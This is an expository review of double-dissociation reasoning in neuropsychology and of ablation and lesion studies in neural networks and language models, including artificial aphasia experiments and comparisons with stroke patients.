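Shallice also listed kinds of system that can produce double dissociations without having modules, including overlapping processing regions, coupled systems and continuous maps, such as the brain's map of the visual field. One patient might see well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another might have the opposite problem. The two patients form a double dissociation, but it would make little sense to say the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15.

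Neural networks that spread each task over all their units were a harder case. In 1978 Wood stored two patterns in a small network. The patterns differed at only two units, and removing one of these units damaged the memory of one pattern, while removing the other damaged the memory of the second. Shallice thought this had little bearing on brains, where no single neuron is likely to matter so much. Shallice argued that in a fair test, each neuron must have only a small influence before the damage, and the experimenter must not choose which neurons to damage by a complicated procedure designed to produce the result.

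Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network to meet both conditions. It draws shapes by repeatedly calculating

next value = λ × current value × (1 − previous value)

and plotting each value against the one before. The number λ sets the strength of the network's feedback. The result is a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. A large group of units represents each value, so no single unit matters much.

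Suppose the network uses a λ of 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that mostly removes excitatory connections might weaken the feedback by 5%. Loops then get a λ of about 1.95, so the network draws spirals whichever shape it is supposed to draw. Damage that strengthens the feedback by 5% has the opposite effect, so the network can draw only loops. The two abilities doubly dissociate, yet the same units produce both shapes. Dunn and Kirsner's test would not give the wrong answer if only the strength of feedback varied, because improving one ability could only harm the other. Ganis and Chater accepted that one such example doesn't show that brain-like systems often behave this way.

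### Plaut's reading network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a network much closer to the theories that neuropsychologists were debating. The patients had trouble reading either concrete words, such as "rope", or abstract ones, such as "role". According to Bullinaria, the patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. This is a true cross-over, since each patient did better than the other on one type of word.

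The network came from Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*. It learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with small groups of ten units in between. It worked out a word's meaning in two stages:

1. Connections running forward from the letters produced a rough version of the meaning.
2. A loop between the meaning units and ten "clean-up" units gradually pulled the rough version towards the exact meaning of a word the network knew.

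When Plaut removed 20% of the connections leading forward from the letters, the network lost many abstract words but kept most concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in the clean-up loop harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. This happened because the network coded concrete words with more features, which tended to occur together, so it learned to rely on the clean-up loop to restore them. Abstract words had fewer features for the loop to work with, so they depended more on the forward connections producing a good first version of the meaning.

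The network used both stages to read every word, so it had no module specific to concrete or abstract words. Davies describes the result as a pair of complementary resource artefacts. Each stage is a resource used in reading both kinds of word, but damage to the first stage impairs reading of one kind more, and damage to the second impairs reading of the other kind more. Two such resources can produce a true cross-over, which a single resource cannot.

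Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have different effects, depending on which connections happened to be lost. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that damage to either set of connections could harm either kind of word more. This is a problem for neuropsychologists who draw conclusions from single patients, because an unusual patient may have ordinary damage with an unusual effect.

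Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network, which had letter units and meaning units but no units between them. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more. When damage to the connections among meaning units harmed one type of word more, it was always concrete words.

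Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. But their standard was low, since a copy counted if its output was further from the correct meaning for one kind of word than for the other, by any amount. With 100 copies at each level of damage, we should expect some to show the less common pattern by chance. The average difference between the two sets of connections is more informative, and it agrees with Plaut's result.

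### Why larger networks dissociate in only one direction

*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) begins with networks about as small as these. One had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. It had to copy 224 of its 256 input patterns unchanged (the regular patterns) and copy the other 32 with the last three digits flipped (the exceptions). Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 50% of the exceptions but only 0.9% of the regular patterns. Removing another caused errors on 50% of the regular patterns and 25% of the exceptions. Removing a single connection could cause errors on 41.5% of the regular patterns and none of the exceptions.

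Bullinaria and Chater did not interpret this as the strong evidence against inferring modules that it appears to be. Although the network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, a few individual units and connections still had a large influence, and none of them had an identifiable function. Bullinaria reports that in the larger networks they published in 1995, the double dissociations disappeared and only single dissociations remained, with exceptions always easier to lose than regular patterns.

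The cause is the way such networks learn. Training a reading network on "dint" also improves its pronunciation of "tint", because both words need the same changes to the weights. Training it on "pint" makes its pronunciation of "tint" slightly worse, and training it on "comb" makes little difference. Training on regular items therefore helps the network learn other regular items but interferes with learning irregular ones. The network learns regular items sooner and more securely, and loses them only after more damage.

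Bullinaria demonstrated this with a network of ten inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs. It learned 200 regular items, which followed one of two simple rules, and 20 irregular items with random answers. Each output unit sums its inputs from the hidden units and counts as correct if the total is above 2.2 or below −2.2, whichever the item requires. By the end of training, the totals for regular items were further past this threshold than those for equally frequent irregular ones. Damage moved all the totals back towards zero, so irregular items failed first. Removing hidden units, removing connections and shrinking all the weights had much the same effect.

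To check whether a network is large enough for such a test, Bullinaria calculated a contribution ratio for each connection into an output unit:

contribution ratio = (weight × activity of the hidden unit) / total input to the output unit

The ratio should be far below 1. Suppose three hidden units contribute 9, −8 and 2, giving a total of 3. The first has a ratio of 9/3 = 3, and removing it would change the total to −6 and reverse the answer. If 100 units contributed 0.03 each, the total would still be 3, but every ratio would be 0.01 and losing any one unit would hardly matter. With 30 hidden units, Bullinaria's network had many contributions much larger than the total. With 100, it had very few larger than the total. Bullinaria concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before the loss of single units stops producing misleading dissociations.

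Even a large language model could fail this check, because a few of its neurons could dominate a particular answer. The components of a transformer add their outputs in the residual stream, so researchers could calculate a similar ratio for them before interpreting an ablation.

### Frequency and regularity

A well-known simulation seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. In 1993 Marchman trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs and found that damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. But Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Frequent training also makes an item more resistant to damage, so Bullinaria argues that frequency, not regularity, caused the result.

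Bullinaria's own network showed the same reversal. When irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones, the network learned the irregular ones sooner. As damage increased, it first lost more of the regular items and later more of the irregular ones. The two curves crossed, as in the invented example of a resource artefact.

Bullinaria then varied the ratio of frequencies over five orders of magnitude and found that almost any dissociation was possible at some ratio. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, there were strong dissociations in both directions. Bullinaria could also produce a true cross-over by comparing a network that had lost hidden units with one that had lost connections, and choosing the right amount of damage for each. This required both kinds of damage, because with only one kind the more heavily damaged network would do worse on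 everything.

This is an important concession, because Bullinaria and Chater had suggested that fully distributed networks produce only single dissociations, and this network could produce a double dissociation without any modules. It required a careful balance between two factors and two kinds of damage, but such a balance may not be rare in language. Irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often, so those that survive are mostly frequent. Anyone who compares a language model's performance on regular and irregular forms has to deal with the same confound, because the irregular forms will usually have been more frequent in training.

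### A disagreement about a word

Plaut's title announces a double dissociation without modularity, and Bullinaria and Chater were known for arguing that this does not happen in a properly distributed network. Bullinaria nevertheless thinks all the simulations agree. The two places where Plaut damaged the network contribute to different degrees to reading concrete and abstract words, so damage to them has opposite effects. They are distinct parts with distinct roles, though not modules in the conventional sense. According to Bullinaria, the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules, and researchers would do better to describe their models and avoid the word.

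By Coltheart's definition, neither stage of Plaut's network is a module for concrete or abstract words, because both stages handle every word. By Barrett and Kurzban's definition, each stage might well be a module, since one produces a first version of the meaning and the other refines it. A neuropsychologist who saw only the damaged network's scores would be right to infer two parts with different roles, but would be mistaken to name them after the two kinds of word.

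Bullinaria's explanation doesn't account for all of Plaut's results. If damage to the same set of connections can harm concrete words in one case and abstract words in another, the difference between the two stages can't explain it. Some of these cases may come from the network's small size. It had only ten units between letters and meaning, which is very few by Bullinaria's standard, so single connections may have had a large influence.

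### Damage to a microprocessor

In all these simulations, researchers argued about what the network's parts were. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead simulated a chip whose parts engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They then disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

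Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for some games but not others, and some were needed for only one. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would form a perfect double dissociation. The results would also pass Dunn and Kirsner's test, because some lesions affect the games together and others affect them in opposite ways.

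Yet the chip has no Donkey Kong module. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it depends on an operation the chip can no longer perform. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading" and doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

The chip does have modules of another kind, including registers for storing numbers and a unit for arithmetic. A double dissociation correctly shows that different transistors do different things, but it wrongly suggests that the chip divides its work by game rather than by operation. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Similarly, experiments on language models may find parts that seem specific to mathematics or law only because the researchers chose those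 subjects for their tests.

### What Chater and Davies conclude

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering the mind's modules. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but the same digestive system handles both foods, with differences only in some small chemical steps. Two mental tasks could likewise share almost everything except one tiny component each, and damage to those components could produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation.

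Two tasks can doubly dissociate even if neither has so much as a tiny component of its own. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter may each get blisters where their own event rubs the hand most. Each may then be unable to do their own event but still manage the other's, although both events use the whole hand.

In Chater's last example, both tasks normally use each part to the same extent. Someone stands up and uses their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If their right hand is injured, they can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. If their legs are injured, they can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from which back-up strategies are available for each task. This is a serious possibility for networks too, since a part may seem unimportant to a task only because another part can replace it.

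Chater doesn't dismiss evidence from brain damage. Even a single dissociation can count heavily against a theory that can't explain it. Davies describes such a case from memory research. In the 1960s the leading theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted the theory, with normal short-term memory but no ability to store new long-term memories. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice replied that this was theoretically impossible. KF's case completed a double dissociation with HM's, but it also counted against the theory by itself, because the theory had ruled it out.

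Davies's conclusion about double dissociations is more moderate than Chater's. They don't prove that there are separate modules, but no scientific evidence proves an explanatory theory in that sense. Neuropsychologists should ask which available theory best explains the evidence. A double dissociation can strengthen the case for a theory with two modules, and simulations such as Plaut's are useful because they provide serious alternatives.

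Plaut and others proposed such a rival explanation for the reading patients. In their theory, a direct route from letters to sounds can learn every kind of word, including irregular ones, while a second route goes through meaning. Because the second route also helps with pronunciation, the direct route may never fully learn the irregular words. Damage to the route through meaning then exposes this weakness and produces a patient like KT, while damage to the direct route produces one like WB. This theory also has two routes, but neither is reserved for irregular words.

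Some patients with damaged knowledge of meaning still read irregular words well, which seems to contradict the theory. Its defenders reply that these patients' direct routes had learned more before the injury. Coltheart objects that this reply is circular because nobody can check how the work was divided beforehand. Researchers could check this division in an artificial network before damaging it.

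Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how the weighing works:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with two modules / probability of the evidence with one)

In an invented example, a brain has two locations. If it has one module, the chance that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If it has two modules, there is an even chance that they occupy separate locations. In that case, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.1 when the patients' damage is in different locations and zero when it is in the same location. If both modules are instead spread over the whole brain, the chance is 0.001, the same as with one module.

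Without knowing where the damage is, the probability with two modules is

½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255

The evidence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two modules by 25.5. If scans show that the patients' damage is in different places, the figure rises to 50.5, so Teuber had a good reason to ask for different locations. But even with the scans, someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against two modules would still think a single module about twice as likely.

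For people, these probabilities are mostly guesses. Networks allow researchers to estimate them by experiment. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) trained a single-route network to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation is

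2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

Davies gives this figure for the probability of the evidence if there is only a single route. It makes a double dissociation look like very strong evidence for two routes, but only if the two cases are picked at random. Of the about 94 million possible pairs of damaged copies, 126 form a double dissociation, so anyone who searches all the pairs will find one. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly describes the double dissociations in its single-route network as the expected tails of a bell curve.

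Neuropsychologists are in effect searching for dissociations when they publish the most striking patients they meet, as is a researcher who tries thousands of ablations and reports the two with the most opposite effects. The relative number of cases in each direction is more informative than one such pair. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that damage to a single route produces one kind of dissociation much more often than the other, while damage to two separate routes might produce the two more evenly. Davies suggests testing this by applying the same random damage to a network with one route for regular verbs and another for irregular ones.

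## What deliberate damage to language models shows

A stroke makes a poor experiment. It often damages several neighbouring brain regions that share a blood supply, and few patients have taken a detailed language test beforehand. The 278 patients in Yang, Guan and colleagues' *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) had their strokes almost four years earlier on average, so their brains had had time to adapt. Researchers can also disrupt a healthy person's brain with magnetic stimulation, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that this method is coarse. Controlling neurons with light is more precise, but researchers can do it only in animals.

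An experimenter can damage any part of a language model any number of times and compare each result with the intact model. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. They damaged one of its 1,024 experts, tested the model on grammar and meaning, then restored the expert and moved on to the next. The results can still mislead because of what the damage does and how the rest of the model responds.

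### What replaces the missing part

Zero ablation can mislead because neurons are rarely at exactly zero in normal use. If the model fails, the cause may be the missing information or later layers receiving values that never occurred in training. Replacing a neuron's value with its average is usually safer, but the average can be unfamiliar too. For example, a neuron that is near 0 half the time and near 10 the other half averages about 5, a value it never takes. Using the neuron's value from another input avoids this problem. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* reports that no similar technique is known for damaging weights, the method used in most of the studies of language disorders described below.

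Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how far different ablations go. They studied neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true. Suppose one such neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the midpoint is 4. If an ablation sets the neuron to v while the model reads the true statement, its dose is

dose = (v − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

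A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the false statement. In this invented case, zero ablation has a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, so it pushes the model towards "false" twice as strongly as the false statement would. If the neuron's average over many texts is 5, mean ablation has a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal. Two researchers could therefore ablate the same neuron and disagree about its importance only because they used different doses.

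The method used to damage a model sometimes affects the results. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, got similar results whether they replaced weights with zeros or averages. But when Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce the naming errors of 81 patients, adding random noise to a model's weights reproduced the full pattern of errors for 36.5% of the patients, while setting weights to zero did so for only 6.7%.

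### How much to remove, and from where

Any large lesion does some general harm, so researchers such as Hod and colleagues compare it with random lesions of the same size. But a lesion's size doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed 1% of the weights in the components they targeted in Qwen2.5-7B, choosing weights that mattered across several languages. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than picking tokens at random. Lesions aimed at weights that mattered mostly to one language did more selective damage, and the model kept working.

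A random lesion is therefore a weak control for a lesion aimed at important weights. If the targeted lesion does more harm, the damaged weights matter more than most, but they might matter to all of the model's abilities. To show that they matter to grammar in particular, for example, researchers would need a second targeted lesion that does about as much harm overall but spares grammar.

The location of the control lesion matters too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Pythia-2.8B. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence of tokens repeated, a standard test for induction heads. Removing the same number of heads from the rest of the model destroyed only 2.9%. However, the group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few other heads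 for a separate control. A control matched layer by layer had to include 222 heads from the group, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of the gain. It is hard to tell whether the model depends on these particular heads or on having enough working heads in those layers.

### Parts that respond to the damage

Removing an important part can also have little effect. In the same study, removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed as much as 63.7% of the gain in one model, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that help a model with 410 million parameters identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. Removing such heads from early layers did more harm than removing other heads, but the difference had disappeared by the final layers, so someone who looked only at the model's output would have missed it.

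One explanation is redundancy, where other parts were already doing the same job. Another is self-repair, where other parts change what they do after the damage. An early example of self-repair came from the task in which a model must work out who received a ring. When researchers removed the heads that copy the right name, "backup" heads did more of the copying. In 2023 researchers named a wider pattern of this kind the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda did the most systematic study and concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

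Some of this apparent repair has a simple cause. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of whatever token the model currently predicts. If an experimenter removes the earlier heads that promote that token, this head suppresses it less, and so seems to compensate for the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether such responses begin only after damage. A part that switches on when another fails should do nothing at first and then change suddenly. A part that always opposes the other in proportion to its signal should change in a straight line as the signal weakens. They varied the dose to one or two important neurons in each of four models and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions in the models' activations. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and the responses roughly followed

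contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 68 parts, 52 had negative slopes. These "counterweights" counteract the important neurons even in an undamaged model, and do so less as the neurons' signal weakens. The other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these parts. Ahmad and colleagues had picked them because their weights link them to words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

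*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers progressively removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M. The backup heads contributed more as the removals went on, while the suppressing heads had almost stopped suppressing by the tenth. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still responded, but the backup heads hardly did. The backup heads must therefore have been responding to some less direct effect of losing the retrieval heads.

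### Farah's locality assumption

Neuropsychologists had already argued about this problem in brains. *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994) criticised the "locality" assumption that undamaged parts go on working as before, a premise of arguments from double dissociation. *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption* (Crusio, 1997) described the assumption more bluntly, as roughly equating a structure's function with what goes wrong when it is damaged.

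Critics disputed parts of Farah's argument. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) replied that many neuropsychologists already avoided the assumption, and that they could do so without accepting that the mind works like a network in which many units share each piece of knowledge. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) asked how Farah's own computer models violated the assumption.

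After an ablation, the other parts of a language model keep their weights, so each would still give the same output for the same input. In this sense they work as before, and the locality assumption is exactly true. But they now receive different inputs, so they contribute differently to the model's answer. For example, a counterweight can go from opposing the right answer to supporting it, even though it still follows the same rule.

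This undermines the inference that Crusio described. A deficit shows what the rest of the model can't do without the damaged part, which may be much less than what that part normally does. Deficits in brains are even harder to interpret, because brains can also reorganise during recovery, whereas a language model's weights change only if someone retrains it.

### Severity and the kind of error

Lesions in language models can also produce resource artefacts, since one task may need more of the model intact than another. A similar problem arises with the kinds of error a model makes, which can change with the severity of the damage. When Yang and colleagues added noise to one layer of a model that names pictures, accuracy fell from 96.5% at the mildest setting to 0.6% at the most severe. As they increased the noise in a late layer, the model first answered with related words and later with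 invented ones.

In the model, damage to the same layer could produce these two kinds of error, depending on how severe it was. A clinician who saw them in different patients might think that the patients had damage to different parts of the language system. To show that two layers have different roles, researchers would need to compare the effects of damaging each one at similar overall accuracy, or across a range of severities.

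### Giving language models aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Neuropsychologists have long taken this contrast as evidence that grammar and meaning depend on different parts of the brain, so several groups have tried to reproduce the contrast in language models.

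Wang and colleagues' 2025 study replaced the weights of chosen experts with random numbers. This erases what an expert has learned but leaves it active, as damaged brain tissue may be. When experts were damaged one at a time, the model's grammar score fell for 1,020 of the 1,024 experts and its meaning score fell for 551, though most of these effects were tiny. The 15 experts whose damage lowered the grammar score most and the 15 whose damage lowered the meaning score most had four in common, including one in the first layer that ranked first on both lists. Two random lists of 15 would share about 0.2 experts on average. Wang and colleagues left the four shared experts out of their larger lesions, which makes grammar and meaning look more separate than they are in the intact model.

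They then damaged the most harmful 10% of the experts that mattered to each ability. The score for meaning, a correlation with people's judgements of how similar two sentences are, fell from 0.569 to 0.107. Accuracy on grammar, which required choosing the grammatical sentence from each pair, fell from 75.4% to 57.4%. As a share of the original scores, these are losses of 81% and 24%. But guessing would get half of the grammar questions right, so the model lost

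(75.4 − 57.4) / (75.4 − 50) = 71%

of its advantage over guessing. The large difference between the two abilities mostly disappears. The lesions also differed in size, at about 55 experts for meaning and 102 for grammar.

The damaged models' answers resembled the two kinds of aphasia. Asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, one model wrote vaguely about "the process of a process" and the other got stuck repeating "classic". However, the study reports no random lesions of the same size. It also gives each damaged model's score only on the ability it was meant to lose, so the scores don't show that the other ability survived.

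Wang and colleagues also retrained the undamaged experts on everyday conversations. Accuracy on grammar recovered to 65.4%, and after a larger lesion, the score for meaning rose from 0.089 to 0.210. Retraining on part of the grammar test raised accuracy on the rest to 98.9%, above the intact model's 75.4%. That last result is weak evidence of recovery, because an intact model might have improved just as much with the same retraining.

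*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a second study with the same lead author, added a random control and a conventional model, OLMo, which has no separate experts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each model on the speech of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which parts contributed most to learning it. Then they damaged up to 2% of the parts in the original models, about 20 experts in OLMoE. They tested the damaged models on questions from the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that gives an overall score out of 100.

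Random lesions lowered the score, and targeted lesions of the same size lowered it more. In OLMo, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a mixture-of-experts model separates the two kinds of aphasia more clearly.

This is modest evidence, because an overall score measures how severe an impairment is. Two lesions that harmed the same abilities to different degrees would also produce different scores. Separate scores for fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming would be more informative. The intact models also scored only 94.0 to 94.8, just above the clinical cut-off of 93.8, so even slight damage could count as aphasia. A separate classifier labelled 80 to 95% of outputs as the intended kind of aphasia, but those outputs came from the fine-tuned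 models, not the damaged ones.

### Searching for the right lesion

Many damaged models don't sound like patients at all. They produce stray brackets or repeat a phrase endlessly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to tell such "model scrambles" from healthy speech and several kinds of aphasia. Its authors used the classifier to search for lesions in three steps:

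1. Silence each attention head alone, and rank the heads by how likely the classifier thinks it is that the model's answer shows the target aphasia.
2. Silence the highest-ranked heads together, adding more until this probability passes 50%.
3. Restore heads as long as the probability stays above 50%, so that every head left in the lesion is needed.

The main comparison had 42 settings, covering seven models, two speaking tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any kind). The new search reached its target in 38 settings. An earlier method, which zeroed the weights with the largest estimated effect on the model's predictions, did so in two. The comparison was tilted towards the new search, because the same classifier guided the search and scored its results. But human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the search's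 success wasn't just an artefact of the classifier.

The search shows that damaging some set of heads can make a model produce text like a patient's, but not that the model has a part for the ability the patient has lost. Shallice asked experimenters not to choose damage by a complicated procedure designed to produce the result, which is how this search chooses it. The lesions for different kinds of aphasia also shared many heads, which counts against a clean division between grammar and meaning.

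### Comparing whole patterns of symptoms

Roll and colleagues damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, without aiming for a particular kind of aphasia. Each of their 2,528 lesions zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one weight matrix in an attention or MLP block. They gave the models tasks from the Text Aphasia Battery, such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 112,426 outputs for symptoms. They scored 6,000 human responses in the same way, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

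The symptoms were mostly the same, but their frequencies were very different:

| Symptom | Human responses | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The combinations differed too. Among texts that human experts had checked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the profile of a classic type of aphasia, but none of 255 model texts did. Most of the human texts didn't fit one either, so a loose resemblance to "Broca's aphasia" is easy to achieve. Like Wang and colleagues, Roll and colleagues found that the effects of some lesions resembled some kinds of aphasia more than others, but these differences were much smaller than those between the models and patients.

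Some of these differences may come from the method. Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition loops, and changing this rule altered how symptoms combined. It is also unclear whether the results apply to larger models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging one layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several at once did.

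The study found some division of labour, but it differed from the textbook account. Damage to MLP blocks more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention did relatively more harm to fluency and the sound-like form of words. The differences were small but similar across the three model families. Grammar problems were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and fluency problems after damage about 60% of the way through the model. These patterns suggest that the parts have different roles, but the test's categories may not describe those roles accurately.

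### Matching individual stroke patients

Yang and colleagues asked whether a damaged model could reproduce one patient's errors. They used LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images, and a standard test in which people name 175 pictures. The test sorts responses into seven categories, including correct answers, related words, invented words and no answer. They left out 17 pictures that the intact model got wrong and scaled up the model's scores on the other 158.

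The researchers varied the layer, the share of its units they damaged and the strength of the noise, which gave 4,000 combinations. They tested each combination on 50 random choices of units, for 200,000 lesions in total. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one lesion matched the patient's scores in six or more categories. A score counted as a match if it differed from the patient's by no more than patients' own scores vary when they repeat the test.

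The best match out of 200,000 attempts is weak evidence by itself. When Yang and colleagues drew only five combinations at a time, they matched 34.9% of patients. Artificial sets of scores, with realistic numbers in each category but no realistic links between categories, matched 25.8%. The model's errors therefore combine in somewhat human ways, but most of the 97.8% comes from the size of the search. Yang and colleagues matched 55.8% of patients when they used the best combination for each patient but a typical choice of units.

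The model's errors did not match those of some patients, whose most common error was a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "pair" for "pear". Such words made up an average of 38% of these patients' answers, but no more than about 8% of the model's answers on average, even for the layer most prone to them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't look up words by their sound.

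Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used the same model and tried to connect its errors to places in the brain:

1. They used data from up to 214 patients to predict the damage in 24 brain regions from a patient's errors.
2. They added noise to the model's layers and applied the same formula to the model's errors, which gave an imaginary brain lesion.
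3. They compared this with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the lesions of randomly chosen patients.

The patients with similar errors were the better match for 67.1% of the lesions tested on picture naming and 68.3% of those tested on sentence completion, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

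This comparison can't show much about the model's organisation. The formula was fitted to the same group of patients, so it should give roughly the right lesion for any realistic set of errors, even an invented one. Fridriksson and colleagues accept that the link between kinds of error and brain regions may come from the patients' data and not from the model. A useful control would be to apply the formula to invented errors and check whether the model's errors predict lesions more accurately. Two of the authors have stakes in companies with patents related to the method.

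### Whether similar symptoms mean similar organisation

Similar symptoms support similar organisation only if they would be unlikely without it. The evidence so far suggests that they would not be very unlikely. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment, adding noise only to the units most involved in naming pictures. The model matched patients no better than when they damaged units anywhere in the layer. If the resemblance came from specialised language units like those of the brain, damaging those units should have made the match closer. Yang and colleagues say that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms.

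The two stroke comparisons also differ on where functions are in the model. Yang and colleagues found that related-word errors came mostly from noise in layers 17 to 29 and that early layers were the most fragile. Fridriksson and colleagues found that these errors peaked in layers 8 to 20 and that early layers were fairly robust. Both groups used the same model and kind of noise, but they used different ranges of noise and sorted errors differently. If such choices can shift a function's apparent location by ten layers, it is too early to compare that location with one in the brain.

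Predicting new symptoms would provide stronger evidence. Someone with Broca's aphasia speaks haltingly whether they are telling a story or explaining a recipe. So if a lesion found with one task has removed something like what the patient lost, it should produce the same problem in other tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that the effects of its head lesions were limited by the kinds of text the classifier was trained on. Another method, which left every head working, generalised better. It shifted the model's activations by the average difference between those produced by reading patients' speech and those produced by reading healthy speech. The model may therefore represent what aphasic speech is like across many tasks without having a separate part whose loss would cause such speech.

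## Whether language and reasoning use separate parts of a language model

The studies of aphasia looked for divisions within language, such as one between grammar and meaning. A larger question is whether a model handles language as a whole separately from reasoning. Most researchers who study this question base their expectations on the human brain.

### The brain's language network

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues hold that a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, processes language and does little else. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of evidence. In brain scans, this language network responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.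 Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

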